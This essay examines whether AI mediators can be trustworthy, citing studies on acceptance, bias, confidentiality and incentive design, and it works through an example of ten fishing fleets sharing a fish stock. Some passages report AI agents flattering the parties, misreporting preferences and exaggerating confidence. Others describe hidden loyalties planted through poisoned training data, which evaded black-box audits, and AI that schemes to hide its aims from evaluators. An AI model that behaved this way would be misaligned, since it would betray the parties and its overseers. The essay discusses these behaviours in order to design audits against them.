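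People seem to view AI mediation more favorably once they have tried it. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025) reports an online experiment with 1,000 people on court-annexed mediation, which a court arranges for people in a lawsuit. It tested a chatbot as mediator and an AI as author of the proposed settlement. People were skeptical at first, but much less so after they went through the process and read the proposal. They often rated AI-written proposals as fairer and more accurate than human-written ones, but neither use of AI significantly changed their willingness to accept the terms. An online exercise may not predict what people would do in their own lawsuits.

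In Hale and Gratch's study of a dispute over a basketball jersey, sellers were told only afterward which of the other participants had been AI. The AI mediator's calming effect might therefore be weaker if people knew from the start that it was an AI.

For decisions that bind the parties, adding a human can restore acceptance. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions in sentencing, bail and arbitration, where the parties let a third person decide their dispute. People considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human made the final decision after consulting an algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely reviewed it. Among Black liberals, it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm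 look legitimate.

Acceptance of AI may also depend on the kind of dispute. In two studies with 1,384 and 596 Japanese participants, Fujita and Watamura (*Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*) found differences in acceptance that people's general attitudes did not explain.

A developer could therefore make a mediator more acceptable by hiding that it is an AI or by adding a nominal human reviewer. Neither would make it more trustworthy, and hiding that it is an AI would keep the parties from giving informed consent.

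To deserve trust, the mediator must have no hidden loyalty, keep secrets, represent each side faithfully and resist manipulation. The arrangements around it must reward honest reports, enforce commitments, let others check the mediator's decisions, allow people to appeal or leave, and have the consent of everyone they bind.

### Hidden loyalties

A mediator has a hidden loyalty if it consistently favors one party, its developer or its host state without disclosing this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how an attacker could create such a loyalty by adding material to a model's training data. In the most advanced form, the model would promote the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger phrase. They think current models aren't capable enough to do this but may be soon. Favoritism can also arise by accident. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*,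 xAI acknowledged unintended behavior in one of its models that came from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

The clearest sign of bias in an AI mediator would be terms that change when only the parties' names change. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested seven open-weight models with pairs of legal questions about international conflicts, including violations of maritime law. Each pair described the same events but swapped the aggressor and the target. Another AI model scored how unevenly the two answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

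All seven models treated the two countries less evenly, by 0.5 to 2.1 points, when the countries were in conflict or political tension than when the countries were fictional or had no recent conflict. Some models often refused the task, or disputed the facts of the scenario, for only one of the two countries. Abboud and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to low, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would help.

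An auditor could run the same test on proposed settlements by swapping only the parties' names and seeing whether the terms change. But a mediator with a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances could pass. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning a model from outside mostly missed a loyalty they had planted, while checks of its training data detected it.

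The auditor therefore needs access to the training data and must not work for anyone who might benefit from the loyalty. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI*, every institution now able to evaluate leading models for the US government belongs to the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for loyalty to itself. If an AI mediated between states, each side would want to send its own inspectors.

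### Keeping secrets

Confidentiality means that what a party says in private reaches the others only with that party's permission. A mediator could reveal secrets in response to a prompt injection, or through the terms it proposes. Suppose Omar tells the mediator that he would settle for 3.2 points, and it then proposes terms worth exactly 3.2 to him. If Ruth knows how he values the van and the clients, she can guess his limit.

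To test for this, a researcher could run the same mediation twice, changing only Omar's secret, and ask people playing Ruth which version they had seen. If they were right much more than half the time, the mediator would be leaking information. However, a mediator that never leaked anything couldn't adapt its proposals to what Omar told it. The parties have to decide how much to reveal in exchange for a better deal.

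Separating the mediator's tasks can reduce the risk that it reveals one party's private information to another. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a system that interviews one party before a negotiation and receives no information about the others' preferences, so it cannot reveal them at that stage. Hale and Gratch's mediator, by contrast, had access to both sides' priorities throughout.

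### Representing each side

A mediator represents a party faithfully if the party would recognize its own position in the mediator's account, including the conditions it cares about most. Understanding the party is only part of this. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for an imaginary dispute with roommates by talking to either their GPT-4o system or a professional mediator. The system predicted students' preferences with a typical error 36% smaller than the mediators'.

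But the AI agreed with the students too much. About 37% of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a person rated them as less important (down 0.36). The AI may have made students less flexible even though it understood them well. Trust rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the problem didn't show up in the trust ratings. In a second study, new instructions reduced the share of the AI's messages that were affirming to 17%.

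People's priorities also change during a dispute. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the priorities sellers gave before and after the dispute correlated at only 0.58. A mediator that relies on what a party said at the start may no longer represent what that party wants.

The loss may be harder to see in a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that some groups with AI members agreed on wording that was more abstract and contained less information, which could look like ordinary consensus to an outsider.

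Inviting parties to correct a summary is a weak test of its accuracy, because they may not read it. A stronger test would be to deliberately remove an important condition from some summaries and measure how often the parties notice. If they often missed the omission, their approval of other summaries would be little evidence that those were accurate.

### Making honesty pay

Even a mediator's faithful account of what a party said is misleading if the party lied. The rules should therefore make honesty each party's best strategy, as far as private information allows. A sealed-bid auction can do this by charging the highest bidder the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at $40, $65 and $90. If the first two bid honestly, the third wins with any bid above $65 and pays $65. Bidding less than $90 wouldn't reduce that price and could lose the item, so the third bidder has no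 reason to bid anything but $90.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two older Meta models in this auction. One made the honest winning bid in all 30 trials. The other did so only once and otherwise bid between $75 and $100. The item went to the right bidder every time, so checking only the outcome would have missed the difference. Because the false bids changed nothing, they are better evidence of carelessness than of profitable lying.

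Agents have gained by lying under other rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested the Boston mechanism, which considers everyone's first choices before anyone's second, so a participant can benefit from not listing a popular option first. Some agents misreported their preferences and got better matches at others' expense. Under a more complicated procedure, agents that misreported often hurt themselves.

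Rewarding AI agents for accuracy may not be enough to stop them from exaggerating their confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept each agent's answer and evidence the same but changed the reward for its reported confidence. When only the most confident agents were selected, average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to pass the cutoff.

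The same method could test a mediator's rules. A researcher would keep the facts fixed and change only what each party gains from its report. If the reports changed, the rules would be rewarding dishonesty. Some designs do not yet address this problem. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), for example, simulates an AI that finds compromises but leaves misreported preferences to future work.

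### Manipulation and checking

A manipulated mediator changes its terms for reasons other than the facts and the parties' interests. One sign would be parties getting better terms by writing more, sounding angrier or speaking last. The excessive agreement in Bergen and Kraus's first study suggests that private flattery and complaints could work too. To measure the risk, a developer could pay skilled negotiators to influence the mediator without giving it any new facts, then see how much the terms changed.

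A separate program can stop some tricks by negotiating agents. The one Albayaydh and Zhao propose checks every message between agents against agreed rules before passing it on. It rejects messages that break a rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. It also flags suspicious messages and keeps a record. In an auction, each bidder first submits a code computed from its bid. When the bidder later reveals the bid, anyone can confirm that it matches the code, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others.

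The results were modest. Two agents divided two goods, and an even split was worth 75% of the best possible total. Completed deals averaged 75% for the first model and 76% for the second without set rules, 76% and 84% with a fixed message format, and 78% and 83% with the checking program added. The program's clearest effect was to make results more consistent.

In a task that required three agents to agree, they succeeded only once in 24 attempts, possibly because the format was too strict. The program also can't verify whether a party's information is true, so it would be only one part of a trustworthy mediator.

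Other people must be able to check the terms as well as the messages, which requires more than a convincing explanation. In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, a general explanation of the system made people more willing to accept chatbot mediation, but this doesn't show that the explanation was true. A better test would be to give the evidence and the agreed rules to an independent team and see whether it reached the same terms.

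Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* suggests recording which model and version a tribunal uses, letting parties challenge the choice, and having several models decide together. A panel would help if the models had different biases, but if they had all learned the same bias from similar training data, their agreement would make that bias look more credible.

### Enforcement, appeals and consent

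Someone other than the mediator usually has to enforce the terms it proposes. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that, under the current Federal Arbitration Act, US courts can't enforce arbitration awards made by AI alone. A mediator's proposal is easier to enforce because the parties can sign it as an ordinary contract. States would need something like a deposit that a third party could seize. The best test of enforcement is a rehearsal in which one party pretends to break the agreement and the others find out who acts, how quickly and with what authority.

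People also need a way to contest a decision. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, describes an English online court service for people who admit a debt but need time to pay. An algorithm sets the instalments, and anyone unhappy with the result can ask a judge to reconsider. Few appeals could mean the decisions are good, or that appealing is too difficult. A court could find out which by sending test cases with known errors through the system and counting how many ordinary users get them corrected.

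Parties should also be able to leave without being penalized by the mediator or having their secrets exposed. Leaving will still sometimes have consequences. Ruth and Omar can go to court, but a party with no good alternative may have to accept whatever the mediator proposes.

The parties have to consent before the process starts. The American Arbitration Association has an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The association uses it only if both parties agree, according to its article *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future*. A human arbitrator reviews every draft and can revise or reject it, as Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains. But an agreement can bind people who never joined the talks, such as a company's workers. A survey could test whether they know that an AI is involved, what it can decide and how they can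 object.

### What better reasoning changes

Better reasoning would help a mediator meet some of these requirements, but it could also help a biased mediator hide its bias. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an AI capable of scheming could conceal its aims from evaluators. Even without scheming, a stronger model could find a plausible justification for terms that favor one side.

| Requirement | Likely effect of better reasoning |
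| --- | --- |
| No hidden loyalty | May make bias harder to detect |
| Confidentiality | Helps the mediator notice leaks, but also helps other parties infer secrets |
| Faithful representation | Helps, if the mediator doesn't simply agree with each party |
| Rules that reward honesty | Helps in designing rules, but also helps parties find profitable lies |
| Resistance to manipulation | Helps the mediator spot tricks and the parties invent them |
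| Decisions others can check | Helps if others can repeat the work; hurts if they rely on a persuasive explanation |
| Enforceable commitments | Little effect without someone who has the power to enforce them |
| Appeals and exit | Little effect on people's right to use them |
| Consent | Little effect, because it depends on people's choice |

### Checking the list

Research on how people manage shared resources suggests that these nine requirements are incomplete. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had maintained shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. She identified eight principles that their arrangements tended to have in common.

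| Ostrom's principle | Closest requirement for a mediator |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | None |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs and benefits fairly | None |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Consent |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Decisions others can check |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations | Enforceable commitments |
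| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Appeals |
| Governments respect users' right to make their own rules | None |
| Large systems have several levels of organization | None |

A mediator could therefore meet all nine requirements and still propose rules that don't suit the place, or that a government later overrides. Consent also has to continue after people sign, because Ostrom's communities could change their rules as conditions changed. Her principles describe arrangements that lasted, so they don't guarantee success elsewhere. They also don't cover hidden loyalties in software, which the communities she studied didn't face.

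*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool closer to an audit, the Democracy Levels framework, which describes how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, has given to a democratic process. At level 0, the authority decides alone. At level 1, the process advises the authority. At level 2, the process's decisions take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them under rules set in advance, and at level 3, they are binding. At level 4, certain events automatically start a binding process, and at level 5, the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes.

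A "system card" then asks whether the process is good enough for that much power. It covers 13 qualities in three groups:

- The quality of the process depends on whether it is representative, informed, deliberative, substantive, robust and understandable.
- Delegation depends on whether the authority has built the process into its work, can bind itself to the results and has committed to doing so.
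- Trust depends on public awareness, participation, accountability and acceptance.

The card ends with a judgment about the highest level of power the system should have. The same approach would suit an AI mediator, which might be good enough to advise a fisheries ministry but not to set quotas that take effect automatically. The card also covers whether people have enough time and information to deliberate, which the nine requirements leave out. However, it has no separate entry for confidentiality or hidden loyalty, and its questions have no passing score, so two assessors could reach different conclusions.

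### Ten fishing fleets

Suppose ten fleets share a stock of 100,000 tonnes of fish that grows by 20% a year before fishing. Each fleet catches 3,000 tonnes a year. The total catch of 30,000 tonnes exceeds the growth of 20,000, so the stock falls to 90,000 tonnes after one year and to almost nothing after six. If each fleet caught 2,000 tonnes instead, the stock would stay the same.

A fleet that kept catching 3,000 tonnes while the others cut back would gain 1,000 tonnes. The stock would end the year 1,000 tonnes smaller and grow by 200 tonnes less the next year. That 200-tonne loss would be split among ten fleets, so the cheater would lose only 20 tonnes, and each fleet therefore has a reason to break the agreement they all need.

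| Step | The mediator's work | Who could cheat | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn | Combine stock surveys, catch records and private interviews | A fleet inflates its past catch, or a government alters its survey | Which boats and waters to include, and whose data to accept |
| Propose | Calculate quotas and look for trades | A developer or host state makes the AI favor one fleet | How fast the stock should recover, and what counts as a fair share |
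| Verify | Compare ships' positions, landings and sales | A crew turns off its tracker, or an inspector takes a bribe | Whether a suspicious record is a violation |
| Enforce | Calculate penalties and notify the authorities | A government protects its own fleet | Penalties, exceptions and appeals |

The first problem is getting honest reports. Suppose the mediator divides the 20,000 tonnes in proportion to each fleet's reported past catch. If one fleet reports 4,500 tonnes instead of 3,000, its quota rises from 2,000 to 2,857 tonnes, while each of the others gets 1,905. If all ten exaggerate equally, each gets 2,000 again, and the mediator still doesn't have accurate catch figures. It would do better to use landing records from before the talks, when nobody knew how those records would affect quotas.

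A fleet might also claim that it will go bankrupt with less than 2,500 tonnes. If fleets can trade quotas, that fleet has to pay for the extra 500, which discourages exaggeration. But trading could let rich fleets buy out poor ones, so the fishing communities should decide whether to allow it.

The mediator can calculate what each plan would do without deciding which is best. If every fleet caught only 1,000 tonnes a year for three years, the stock would grow to 136,400 tonnes. Assuming it still grew by 20% a year, each fleet could then catch 2,728 tonnes annually. Compared with catching 2,000 tonnes every year, each fleet would give up 3,000 tonnes over the first three years and recover them in a little over four more. A fleet with large debts might go out of business before then. Each fleet's inspectors could check for favoritism by swapping the fleets' names and seeing whether the proposed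 quotas changed. Once the fleets chose a plan, their pledges could take effect only if all ten signed.

AI is well suited to verification, which involves comparing many records, but most of the reports it flags could be honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 catch reports are false, and the AI flags 95% of the false reports and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 19 false reports and 49 honest ones, so about 72% of the flagged reports would be honest. People would need to investigate before punishing anyone, and crews would need a quick way to appeal.

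Good rules can make this easier. Ostrom described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and then moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher who found someone else in their spot would notice at once and have good reason to object, so the system needed little outside monitoring. Ten large fleets on the open sea can't watch each other as easily, but they could all see the tracking data.

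If inspectors catch half of all cheaters, a fleet that takes an extra 1,000 tonnes still profits on average unless the penalty is worth more than 2,000 tonnes. Each fleet could deposit the money for that penalty with a bank before the season. Ostrom's principle of starting with small penalties would protect honest crews who make mistakes, but it would also make a first offense more tempting. The fleets have to decide how to balance leniency and deterrence, and port authorities have to be willing to act against their own country's boats.

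### Whether legitimacy requires a human

Meliniotis argues that a more accurate AI still shouldn't have the power to decide legal disputes. In his view, a decision the state will enforce needs a human author who takes responsibility for it, and courts must be able to supervise the process. An AI doesn't believe the reasons it gives and can't answer for them.

Meliniotis considers the objection that the law may have no reason to care who made a decision if an AI's decisions are as good as a person's. Another objection is that human judges can also be biased and sometimes invent reasons after making up their minds. He replies that human biases vary from judge to judge, and that judges have to disclose conflicts of interest and face criticism. One AI could repeat the same bias in every case with nobody responsible for it.

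The argument is weaker against a mediator, because mediators don't impose decisions. If the ten fleets understand a proposal, can refuse it and choose to sign, they are its authors and are responsible for it. This reply fails if refusing isn't a real option, for example if a government would adopt the proposal whatever the fleets said, or if a bank would refuse to lend to any fleet that didn't sign.

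Meliniotis worries most about people who rely on AI while appearing to make the decision themselves, and this concern applies to mediation. An AI's summary of a dispute determines which facts seem important, and people may find it hard to think about the case in any other way. The American Arbitration Association asks parties to confirm that the AI has summarized their arguments accurately, but Meliniotis doubts this safeguard will survive the pressure to save time and money.

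The fleets could write their own list of issues before seeing the mediator's, and compare several proposals instead of editing one. They should also test any human reviewer, since Chen and colleagues found that even minimal review reassures people. They could put serious mistakes into some of the mediator's drafts and count how many the reviewer catches.
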